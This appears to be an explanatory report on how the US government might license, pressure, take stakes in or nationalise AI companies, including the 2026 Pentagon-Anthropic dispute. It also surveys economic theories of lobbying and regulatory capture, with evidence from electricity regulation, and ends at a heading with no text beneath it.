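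On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The California court ruled against the wider boycott.

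On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

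The government can easily apply pressure through contracts, and both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But this pressure didn't get the Pentagon the unrestricted Claude it wanted, and the Pentagon began removing a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite". The pressure may have worked better on the rest of the industry. In January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include a clause allowing "any lawful use", and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. One company's refusal has limited effect as long as a rival accepts the government's terms.

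### Taking a stake

The Trump administration has taken equity in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*. Its influence over each company depends more on the terms than on the size of the stake. It paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto particular decisions, and the R Street Institute reports that the administration has used this power to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

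President Trump and OpenAI have talked about government stakes mainly in terms of money. According to Lichtenberg, Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make Americans "a partnership in this revolution". On 2 July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's March valuation, that would be worth $42.6 billion. Sam Altman has suggested that all the leading developers give 5%, with the shares held in a single public vehicle, and presented the plan as a way for the public to share in the industry's gains. NBC Palm Springs notes that the plan would probably require an act of Congress and that rivals' views were unclear.

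No transfer of shares is known to have followed. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June to sell shares to the public. A listing would complicate any later acquisition, because the government would have to pay a market price and deal with many more owners, possibly including ordinary voters' pension funds.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. American Action Forum explains that the companies would have to issue new shares to pay it. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but these would represent only half of the company.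 The tax would apply to every class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through stock with extra votes. It would also apply to later share issues, which would keep the government's stake at 50%.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also choose representatives for each company's board. These representatives would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even at the expense of profits, and shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so. With half of the votes, the commission could block any resolution that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. Since private shareholders seldom vote as a bloc, the commission would probably win most votes.

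The bill would reach well beyond the frontier laboratories. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that it would cover businesses with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate their AI business. The new company couldn't own shares in a non-AI business, lend to it or share directors with it. Without this separation, the government would own half of Google's search engine along with its models. But 90 days is very little time to divide a company whose search, cloud and AI services share data centres.

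Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. At Parekh's valuations, half of OpenAI and Anthropic is worth little more than $1.2 trillion, so most of the fund would have to be stock in other companies. The bill treats the transfer as a tax so that the government doesn't have to pay for any of the stock. Courts don't normally regard taxes as takings, which require compensation. In 2015, however, the Supreme Court held that the government owed raisin growers compensation for the part of their crop it had made them hand over. Shareholders would no doubt argue that giving up half of a company is closer to the raisin growers' case than to paying income tax. If they won, the government would owe them the value of what it took, and the bill would lose its main financial advantage.

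According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If reintroduced in the new Democratic Congress, it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues for democratic control. He says the public has a claim to AI models, much as Norwegians have a claim to their country's oil, because developers trained them on books, code, art and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without permission or payment. He also argues that a handful of executives shouldn't decide how a technology that may transform everyone's work develops. Voting shares would let the public's representatives object before a company acted, for example to prevent widespread job losses. The public's contribution to the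 training data supports a share of the profits better than it supports control, which depends more on how much these decisions affect people who have no say in them.

Critics doubt that a government can own these companies and also regulate them fairly. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, points out that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. American Action Forum sees a conflict with competition law, which generally forbids one person to serve as a director of two competing companies. Under the bill, the commission must not coordinate competitors' conduct, yet it would put representatives with the same official goals on all their boards. And if a president could dismiss commissioners over their votes, the White House would in effect control half of the votes in the AI industry.

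### Rescuing a failing company

A company that is running out of money can't easily refuse a new owner. In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government took 79.9% of its equity in return. The government later put about $50 billion into General Motors and owned about 61% of the company after its 2009 bankruptcy. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, so it couldn't repeat the AIG deal, and a rescue of one AI company would probably need new legislation.

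In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (2026) argue that the government should be ready to turn both companies into public agencies if investors decide they will never make a lasting profit. They observe that this may happen even though many people find the companies' products useful, since frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while free competitors are only slightly behind. Under their proposal, research and product development would work like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the computing side would work like a public water or electricity utility. The agencies could then publish how their models work and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence.

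This plan would be cheap, since shares in a failed company cost little. The compute commitments would remain, but a bankruptcy court could release the government from many of them. Keeping the researchers would be harder. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service, and they accept that some employees would leave. Those employees might have few better offers if the whole industry had collapsed. But if only OpenAI and Anthropic had failed, Google and Meta could hire the best of them, and the government would own two laboratories that were falling behind. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which the essay cites, already run public AI laboratories, but on a far smaller scale. Judging by Parekh's valuations, investors still expect OpenAI and Anthropic to do very well.

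The government could also rescue a company without taking ownership. In jhallard's scenario, it guarantees a struggling laboratory's debts and compute contracts because the laboratory's collapse would hurt the cloud companies and much of the stock market. In return, it demands board seats, regular reports and more classified work. The government would then share control without buying shares, although it could lose a lot of money on the guarantees.

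### A single national project

The best-known case for state control on grounds of national security is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to surpass humans within a few years and to give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He argued that private laboratories could not protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that a start-up's chief executive should not command them. He predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build them by 2027 or 2028. The companies might formally agree to pool their work under government direction, much as large defence contractors work for the Pentagon, so the government wouldn't necessarily buy them.

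Congress would have to fund such a project, and the sums would be enormous. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026, almost four times the federal government's entire research and development budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. The government could spend less by reserving private data centres for its own use, but it would have to compensate their owners, and their other customers would be short of computing power.

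Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that an American project would also need to stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced models away from terrorists and avoid provoking a war. They agree with Aschenbrenner that central control would make it easier to apply safeguards and prevent misuse, but they consider the project too dangerous and would prefer an international agreement to halt frontier development.

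Aschenbrenner was right that national security would lead the government to intervene. In 2026 officials threatened to compel Anthropic to serve the armed forces on the government's terms, later forced it to suspend a leading model, and pressed OpenAI to limit the initial customers for one of its models. But the pooled project he forecast had not appeared by December 2026, though his forecast runs until 2028. The companies were still competing, and the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models rather than absorbing the company.

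So far, events fit the soft nationalisation thesis better. On this view, the government will add controls one by one as its worries grow and will turn to full ownership only as a last resort, partly because a takeover would disrupt some of the country's largest companies. The main objection is that this assumes officials regard AI as a fairly normal technology. If they came to believe that the next model could decide a war or escape human control, they might accept legal and financial costs that look prohibitive today.

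### What a takeover might destroy

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that any form of public ownership would damage the process that produced these companies. Nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so many firms try different ones and the market eliminates the failures. Several of today's leading developers were unknown to the public a few years ago. If officials were part-owners, they would have to decide which firms and methods to support, and would have reasons to protect the ones they chose. Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who helped to abolish the federal airline regulator after concluding that it had come to equate the public interest with the interests of existing airlines. Thierer would instead address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes and general regulation.

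The argument is strongest against a monopoly and weakest against a small stake without votes, which would give officials no say over technical choices, but Thierer rejects both. Kahn's example concerns a regulator of private companies, so it counts against strict licensing at least as much as against ownership. The high cost of compute already keeps most newcomers away from the frontier, so there is less open competition to lose than in the early internet industry. But Thierer's worry about speech doesn't depend on competition. A government that can use a golden share to keep a steel plant open could also use one to influence a model's answers to hundreds of millions of people.

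jhallard doubts that a government could take the most valuable part of a laboratory at all. It can seize servers and weights, but much of the knowledge of how to train the next model is unwritten and divided among a small number of specialists. Californian law lets them move freely to a competitor, and many are already rich enough to ignore a pay offer. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, when jhallard wrote, still hadn't caught up. Under compulsion, the essay predicts, people would first work more slowly and then begin to leave. Investors and customers would follow, and the government would end up in control of a company that was no longer at the frontier. The weights it had seized would be out of date within months.

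This is a thought experiment, and the events of 2026 support only part of it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their competitor, in the Washington case, so at least some researchers care how the government treats laboratories. But Anthropic kept its technical lead after the Pentagon blacklisted it. Artificial Analysis ranked its models first in June and again in mid-November. Anthropic's resistance to the government may have made its staff more loyal, though. A laboratory that gave in, or one that the government owned, could lose people whom Anthropic kept.

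Unwritten knowledge may also become less valuable as AI does more of the research. jhallard describes how better coding models already help laboratories build the next models faster. If a model could do most of that work by itself, a government that seized its weights and enough compute would need far fewer of the people who built it.

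## What gives a group leverage over policy?

A government that licenses or owns AI companies still has to decide how to use its power, and people outside the government will try to influence those decisions. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have developed theories about who succeeds, mostly by studying subjects such as tariffs, trucking and farm prices. They disagree about what politicians want and what groups can offer them.

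### Few winners and many losers

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would reserve some service for four licensed firms. Without new competitors, the firms could charge more. They would gain $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion each if they shared it equally. The rule would cost 130 million households $100 each a year, or $13 billion in total. The $3 billion difference is waste, for instance because some people give up a service they would have bought at the old price.

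The households may not fight the rule, even though they outnumber the firms and have more at stake in total. Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Defeating the rule would help every household, including those that did nothing, so each household does best if others do the work. If a $20 donation raised the chance of defeating the rule by one in a million, the donor could expect a return of a hundredth of a cent a year. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people in a large group won't act for their common interest, even if they all agree on it, unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward for taking part.

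A $50 million campaign that raised the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points would be worth $250 million a year to a single firm, which would gladly pay for all of it. Olson called a group "privileged" if it is small enough for one member to do this. Even small groups have free riders. If one of the four firms were much larger than the others, it would probably pay for most of the campaign while they shared the benefit. But the four firms will still lobby far more than 130 million households, even if they try to free-ride on each other.

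Real industries often look like this. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole, though, is a large group with the same problems as any other, and Olson did not think it always wins. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for much of business, spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics in the mid-twentieth century, yet business failed to stop the growth of social welfare programmes and progressive taxation. Olson's theory therefore predicts that an industry will do well on narrow questions that matter mainly to it, and less well on questions that divide the whole country.

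Large groups do sometimes organise, and governments can help them do so, even by accident. In 1914 Congress began to share the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would not pay for an agent until local farmers had formed an association, and the agent normally helped its members first, so farmers joined to get the advice. The associations then combined into a national federation, the American Farm Bureau, which had 466,000 members by 1921 and lobbied Congress, where it helped to build a powerful farm bloc.

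The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, objects that large groups also have more resources and more people who might contribute. Women and Black Americans have built much larger social movements than small minorities have. To get started, a movement needs only enough committed people, who may be a tiny share of those who would benefit. If only one household in 10,000 cared enough to campaign against the licence rule, 13,000 households would be campaigning. Olson's argument is most convincing where the stakes are purely financial and small for each person, as they are here. People who see an issue as a matter of justice or survival may act even when they don't gain financially.

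### Regulation as something an industry buys

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A state can do things that no company can, such as taxing people and forbidding them to compete. Stigler listed four favours that an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. In return, the industry supplies the votes and resources that a political party needs.

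Stigler's theory explains why an industry may prefer a licensing rule to cash. A subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains for existing firms. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Consumers could in principle vote against such arrangements, but learning about them takes time. For a household in the licence example, a few hours of reading could cost more than the $100 at stake.

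Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average railway journey was longer, so that trucks competed less with trains. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Better roads would also matter to a regulator who cared only about the public, so that result doesn't help to decide between the theories. The railway result is better evidence for Stigler's theory, and Texas and Louisiana even set a lower payload limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations than for trucks that served only one.

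His evidence on licensing was weaker. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win licensing laws earlier, and looked at when states first licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted the results were not robust.

*George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, notes that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is closely identified with the idea. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, the first of which is that Stigler overclaims. Stigler does qualify his claim, observing that regulation lets outsiders take part in an industry's decisions and shifts influence towards smaller firms, which have more political weight than their output alone would give them. When the US government rationed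 the right to import cheap oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily use and the largest only 3.8%.

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) treats regulation as a balance between the support of consumers and industry, rather than as a purchase. In a simple version, a regulator chooses a price, p, to maximise political support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. A higher price loses support among consumers, while a higher profit wins support from the industry. The regulator raises the price until the support lost from one more small increase equals the support gained.

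This point always lies below the price a monopolist would choose. Profit peaks at the monopolist's price, so a small price cut hardly reduces it. Consumers still welcome the cut, so the regulator gains by making it. A regulator who starts from the competitive price likewise usually gains by giving the industry something. In the licence example, a politician might grant the four licences but cap prices so that the firms gained $7 billion instead of $10 billion. Peltzman's theory predicts that no group gets everything it wants, and studies of electricity prices have tested this.

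Regulation can help established firms even if nobody designed it to. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts Peltzman's later point that rules which improve health or safety on balance can still weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can, and the cost of complying with the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms led many smaller American banks to close or sell. The oil quotas favoured small firms because the government was handing out something valuable, whereas safety tests tend to favour large firms because they cost about the same whatever the firm's size. A licensing system can both hand out something valuable and require tests, so whether it favours large or small firms depends on the details.

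### The price of a favourable rule

Neither Stigler nor Peltzman gave a formula for how much a group must offer. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, supplied one for tariffs. In their model, organised industries tell the government how much they will contribute under each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of the whole population measured in money, and a is the value the government puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is zero, the government cares only about contributions. If a is very large, it hardly notices them.

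Suppose that in the licence example only the four firms have a lobby. The rule would lower general welfare by $3 billion, so the government would adopt it only for at least 3a billion dollars in contributions. The firms would pay up to $10 billion, so they and the government can agree on a price only if a is below about 3.3.

The same condition can be written in terms of the weight the government gives each group's gain or loss. The firms' $10 billion gain counts twice, once as part of general welfare, with weight a, and once through the contributions they are willing to make, with weight 1. The households' $13 billion loss counts only as part of general welfare. The government therefore adopts the rule if (1 + a) × 10 is greater than a × 13. If the households had a lobby too, their loss would also have a weight of 1 + a, and the rule would fail whatever the value of a. Goldberg and Maggi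 (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, make the equivalent point about trade, that the government would choose free trade if every industry had a lobby and every citizen belonged to one.

Goldberg and Maggi used American trade barriers from 1983 to estimate how much weight the government gave to public welfare and how much to lobby contributions. They found weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so a dollar of welfare counted almost 50 times as much as a dollar from a lobby. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, compared tariffs in 54 countries and estimated that the ratio of these weights was about 26 in the United States and only 0.06 in Nepal. Countries with low ratios tended to have a reputation for corruption.

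At a value of 26, the American government would reject the invented licence rule, because the firms would have to contribute $78 billion to get a benefit of $10 billion. But the government in the model objects only to waste, the amount by which the public's losses exceed the firms' gains. W adds up everyone's gains and losses, so taking a dollar from a household and giving it to a firm leaves W unchanged. If the rule cost each household $79 instead of $100, the total cost would be $10.27 billion and the waste only $270 million. The firms could then get the rule by contributing about $7 billion, although it would still take more than $10 billion a year from the public.

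The estimates are also open to doubt. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get protection whenever imports surge. The standard test still produced results consistent with Grossman and Helpman's model, so it may be unable to distinguish the two explanations. And tariffs are a fairly visible policy with many interested parties, so a government might give contributions more weight when it decides on something obscure.

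The weight a government puts on general welfare, *a*, isn't fixed for a country either. Grossman and Helpman (2000) later added elections to the model in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*. In that version, parties put more weight on general welfare when more voters understand the issues and when campaign advertising sways fewer of those who don't. Gawande and colleagues found the same pattern across countries. On this theory, a secret licensing standard would lower *a*, because voters can't judge decisions they don't know about.

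### Free help for allies

Political contributions in the United States seem very small if they are meant to buy policy. Companies, unions and other groups give money to candidates through political action committees. Hall and Deardorff (2006) note in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that the typical contribution had consistently been well under $1,000. They cite a careful study of votes on the 1985 farm bill which implied that farm groups had bought votes by giving an extra $180 each. They also point out that vote-buying is a poor explanation for why lobbyists spend most of their time with politicians who already agree with them, and why legislators listen to think tanks and campaign groups that have no money to give.

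Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists gain influence by giving their allies free labour. Legislators care about more issues than they have time and staff to work on. A lobbyist can supply research, draft amendments and find out how other members will vote. This help changes what legislators work on without changing what they believe. For example, a senator who sincerely wants to improve both rural hospitals and computer security, but has staff for only one, may choose the issue on which an outside group offers to do half of the work.

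On this theory, a group needs officials who share its aims, and expertise won't help a group without them. The theory also implies that influence can be very unequal without corruption, because some groups can pay to give officials far more help than others can. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the conditions for this are relatively uncommon. Their theory concerns legislatures, but it should apply at least as well to a regulator with few technical staff, which would depend on outsiders for analysis it couldn't do itself.

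Lobbyists also sell personal connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator when that senator left office. These lobbyists lost the connection but kept their knowledge of the subject and of Congress, so a drop in revenue could be attributed to the lost connection. Their revenue fell by 24% on average, or roughly $180,000 a year. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

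The study shows what clients will pay for access, but it can't show whether access changed any law, and clients may overestimate its effect. The results are also compatible with Hall and Deardorff's theory, since a senator's former employee is well placed to know what help the office needs and to have that help accepted.

### Getting your way without asking

Some groups may have leverage over policy without lobbying. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in every market economy. Private companies decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to employ. A government can forbid them to do many things but can't usually order them to invest, so it has to give them a reason to. Since voters punish governments for unemployment, officials consider what companies want without being asked.

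In the licence example, officials might believe that the four firms would cancel a new network unless the rule protected them from competition, and so adopt the rule without being paid or lobbied. This kind of power also avoids Olson's free-rider problem. Companies don't have to organise against a policy, because each can decide for its own reasons that an investment is no longer profitable.

Structural power of this kind is hard to test because it may leave no trace. If a government never proposes a tax, researchers can't easily tell whether it feared investors' reaction or disliked the tax. The theory also has to explain why business loses so often. Companies opposed much of the welfare state and then kept investing, which suggests officials can safely ignore some threats. A threat to withhold investment is credible only if the company can afford to carry it out, and powerful only if the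 government can't find someone else to do the work. Workers can also withhold something a government needs, but a strike requires many people to give up their wages at once.

Under state ownership, officials could make the investment decisions themselves, but that might not end this dependence. In *Politicians and Firms*, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1994) model when such a transfer of control makes a difference. Politicians want a company to employ more people than it needs, because jobs win votes, while managers want profits. Either side may hold the control rights, and the two can bargain.

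If a factory loses $50 million a year and keeping it open is worth $30 million a year to a politician, it will close whoever controls it, as long as the two sides can make any deal they like, including bribes. Managers with control will close it because the politician won't offer enough to cover the losses. A politician with control will accept, say, $40 million from the company to let it close, so control determines only who pays whom. If bribes are impossible, a politician with control will keep the factory open, while managers with control will close it.

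Formal control therefore matters most where officials are honest. In a thoroughly corrupt country, a company can bribe officials to get the decisions it wants even after the state has taken control. Where laws against bribery are enforced, giving politicians control changes the outcome, as the US government's golden share did for the steel plant in Illinois. It also changes which outside groups have influence. Workers at a loss-making plant have little to offer a manager, but a politician may need their votes.

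The two cases simplify reality. Politicians who don't control a company can still subsidise it, and because they spend taxpayers' money, they may agree to a price they would never pay themselves. Legal campaign contributions can partly substitute for bribes.

### Whose wishes become policy?

In 2014 the political scientists Gilens and Page published the best-known attempt to measure how much different groups influence American policy. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed change in federal policy. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and people at the 90th percentile, whose household income was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which of the country's most powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and checked whether the government adopted the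 change within four years.

The wishes of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page tested them separately. When they put all three into the same statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens' opinions dropped from 0.64 to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, while that of affluent citizens' opinions fell only from 0.81 to 0.76 and that of interest groups' positions from 0.59 to 0.56. Interest groups' positions had almost no correlation with average opinion, and those of business groups had a slightly negative one, so these groups were not simply passing on what the public wanted.

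Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they agreed with affluent citizens on most questions. This overlap also makes it hard to separate the influence of the two groups. All three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Bashir used a simulation to argue that Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Gilens and Page contested this conclusion in a published response. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns objected that the affluent and the middle class usually rank policies in much the same order, even when their levels of support differ, so policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people who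 get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own, and will lose when their interests diverge.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises a line of research that compares the influence of rich and poor. The writer Morris explains that the problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of a data set disappears when researchers pool the parts. On this account, researchers who looked only at policies on which rich and poor disagreed hid the government's response to the poor. Morris adds that the top tenth of earners includes couples who both teach in public schools. Their opinions are closer to those of the middle class than to those of the very rich, whom ordinary surveys hardly reach.

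The critics have seriously weakened the claim that average citizens have no influence. They have done less to weaken the finding about interest groups, which matters more for a licensing regime. That finding could overstate groups' influence if they choose to support changes that were likely to happen anyway. But it probably understates their influence on technical matters, because the sample is drawn from polls, which ask about prominent issues on which politicians know voters have opinions. Few polls ask what a regulator should accept as proof of safety, and on such questions organised groups may face no opposition.

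### Four sources of leverage

Together, the theories suggest that a group can influence a government through money, information, the power to withhold, and votes.

Money pays for contributions, advertising and lobbyists. It has the most influence on questions that few voters follow and on which no rival group is spending. A group can also convert money into other kinds of leverage, for example by hiring a senator's former staff or paying for research.

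Information such as technical analysis, drafting and warnings about a policy's effects gives a group leverage only if officials can't produce or check it themselves. A government can therefore reduce this leverage by hiring its own experts. Grossman and Helpman add that officials have reason to be wary of advice from anyone with a stake in the outcome. A group with a record of accurate advice may therefore have more influence than a richer one.

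A group can gain leverage by withholding investment, labour, supplies or cooperation. It has more leverage when the government badly needs what it provides and could not soon get it elsewhere. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, for instance, but this had limited effect because other AI companies had accepted them.

Votes are the one source of leverage the law distributes equally, and the households in the licence example would have nearly all of them. A candidate might win support by telling people about the $100. Stigler doubted this would happen often, because a politician who opposed every costly favour to an industry would make a determined enemy each time and earn only mild gratitude from voters who care more about other things. The households' best chance is for the rule to become part of a larger issue that already decides how they vote.

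## What happened to influence when utilities were licensed or publicly owned?

Electricity was one of the first industries in which economists could test these theories. American states began to regulate it at different times, so economists could compare prices and profits with and without state regulation. Governments have also run utilities themselves, and the groups that gained were not always the ones that had asked for public ownership.

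### The bargain with a monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Two electricity companies in the same town would each need their own wires, with only some of the customers to pay for them. But a company without rivals can overcharge. Under the usual American bargain, the state gives one company the exclusive right to serve a territory. In return, the company must accept prices controlled by a public commission and supply everyone in the territory who will pay them.

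From 1879 until about 1907, American cities controlled electric companies through franchises, which were permits to run wires along public streets. According to Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, cities often gave overlapping franchises to several companies so that they would compete. Wisconsin and New York passed laws creating powerful state commissions in 1907, and 27 other states followed by 1914. Technology explains part of the shift from city to state control. Alternating current could travel much further than direct current, and a typical city was too small for an efficiently sized plant. Lyon and Wilson's *Capture or contract?* (2012) calculates that by 1917 such a plant could supply a third of the population of an average state.

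A commission usually starts by working out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

R = O + D + T + (r × B)

Here O is operating costs, D is depreciation (the year's share of the cost of equipment that is wearing out) and T is taxes. B is the asset base, the value of the plant and wires that the company hasn't yet depreciated, and r is the return the commission allows on it. Suppose a company has operating costs of $400 million, depreciation of $100 million, taxes of $50 million and an asset base of $2 billion. With an allowed return of 8%, or $160 million, it needs $710 million in revenue. If it expects to sell 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours, the commission sets the price at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

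Customers repay operating costs with no profit added, so the company makes money only on what it builds. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this can reward overbuilding. Suppose the company needs more power and can either buy it from a neighbour for $20 million a year or build a $300 million plant that will last 30 years. Leaving aside fuel and tax, the plant would cost customers $34 million in its first year ($10 million in depreciation and an 8% return of $24 million), which is $14 million more than buying the power. If investors would have accepted a 7% return, or $21 million, shareholders gain the extra $3 million that year.

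Several studies in the 1970s found that utilities did use too much capital. But they have an incentive to do so only while the allowed return is higher than the return investors require. Geddes reports that by 1981, American utilities' return on equity was almost four percentage points below the interest rate on new debt. Commissions had also begun refusing to let utilities charge customers for plants the commissions judged imprudent. Managers responded by building fewer and smaller plants, even where demand was growing.

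### Did regulation help customers or companies?

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland published a comparison of electricity prices across American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states still had no regulatory commission. After allowing for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydropower, they found that prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5%, which wasn't statistically significant. The result startled economists, who had assumed that regulation made electricity much cheaper.

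The estimate was also wrong. Peltzman explains in an essay in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a coding mistake and the wrong kind of logarithm had shrunk it. Once these errors were corrected, regulation appeared to lower prices by about a quarter and raise output by more than half, though the price effect was still statistically weak.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show that regulation lowered prices, because the regulated states may already have had lower prices. Gregg Jarrell's *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978) compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with those that did so later. According to Geddes's summary, before regulation the early group had prices 45% lower, profits 30% lower and output per person 25% higher. If voters had demanded commissions to stop overcharging, the states with high prices should have adopted regulation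 first. After regulation, prices in the early group rose by 25% and profits by 40%. Lyon and Wilson, however, describe the price result as a slower fall than in other states.

The two studies can be reconciled. If the price in the late-regulating states is set at 100, the price in the early group starts at 55. A relative rise of 25% takes the early group to about 69, which is still much cheaper. A researcher who looked only at the later prices would attribute the gap to regulation, even though regulation had narrowed it.

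Jarrell concluded that utilities wanted state regulation to protect them from competition. But they might also have wanted protection from city officials, some of whom threatened to let in a rival unless they were bribed. A utility that feared such threats would hesitate to build, and might have needed higher prices before it would invest. Other researchers found some support for this explanation, since states with capacity shortages tended to regulate earlier. Lyon and Wilson tested it with census data from 1902 to 1937. Investment should have risen under state regulation if commissions had reassured investors, but it fell substantially, as it would if utilities were using their new protection to charge more and sell less. Capture is therefore the better explanation, although reformers of the period also had sincere reasons to distrust city politics.

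The companies' advantage lasted until the 1970s. Electricity prices fell almost without interruption from about 1925 to 1970, and the public paid little attention to the commissions. Costs often fell before the commissions lowered prices, so the companies kept the difference. In the 1970s fuel, construction and borrowing became more expensive, and the companies applied for large price increases. Consumer groups formed to oppose them, environmental groups joined in, and commissions began to refuse increases that the companies' costs justified. This happened with little change in the law, because customers now had a reason to organise. It fits Peltzman's theory, in which a regulator balances companies' and customers' interests, better than Stigler's, in which the industry gains control of the regulator.

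### Customers who pay for other customers

Some customers benefited from regulation all along. The legal scholar Posner pointed out in *Taxation by Regulation* (1971) that regulated companies often provide unprofitable services for years and cover the losses with profits from other services, a practice known as cross-subsidy. A goal of protecting the companies or imitating competition would not explain this. Posner argued that regulators were in effect taxing one group of customers to pay for benefits to another.

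For example, a company might serve a million urban households that cost $800 a year each to supply and 100,000 rural ones that cost $1,900. If the commission requires a single price, the company has to charge $900 to cover its costs. Each rural household then gains $1,000 a year and each urban household loses $100, so rural households have much more reason to organise. Their subsidy also never appears in a government budget, where a legislator might question it.

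The arrangement also depends on keeping rivals out, because a new company could offer the towns electricity for $850 and leave the old one with the expensive customers. Subsidised customers therefore become allies of the monopoly. The economists Chakravorti and Spiegel, writing about telephone markets, note that a regulator may subsidise a group out of fairness, to make service universal, or because the group is a stronger political base.

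### What FirstEnergy paid for

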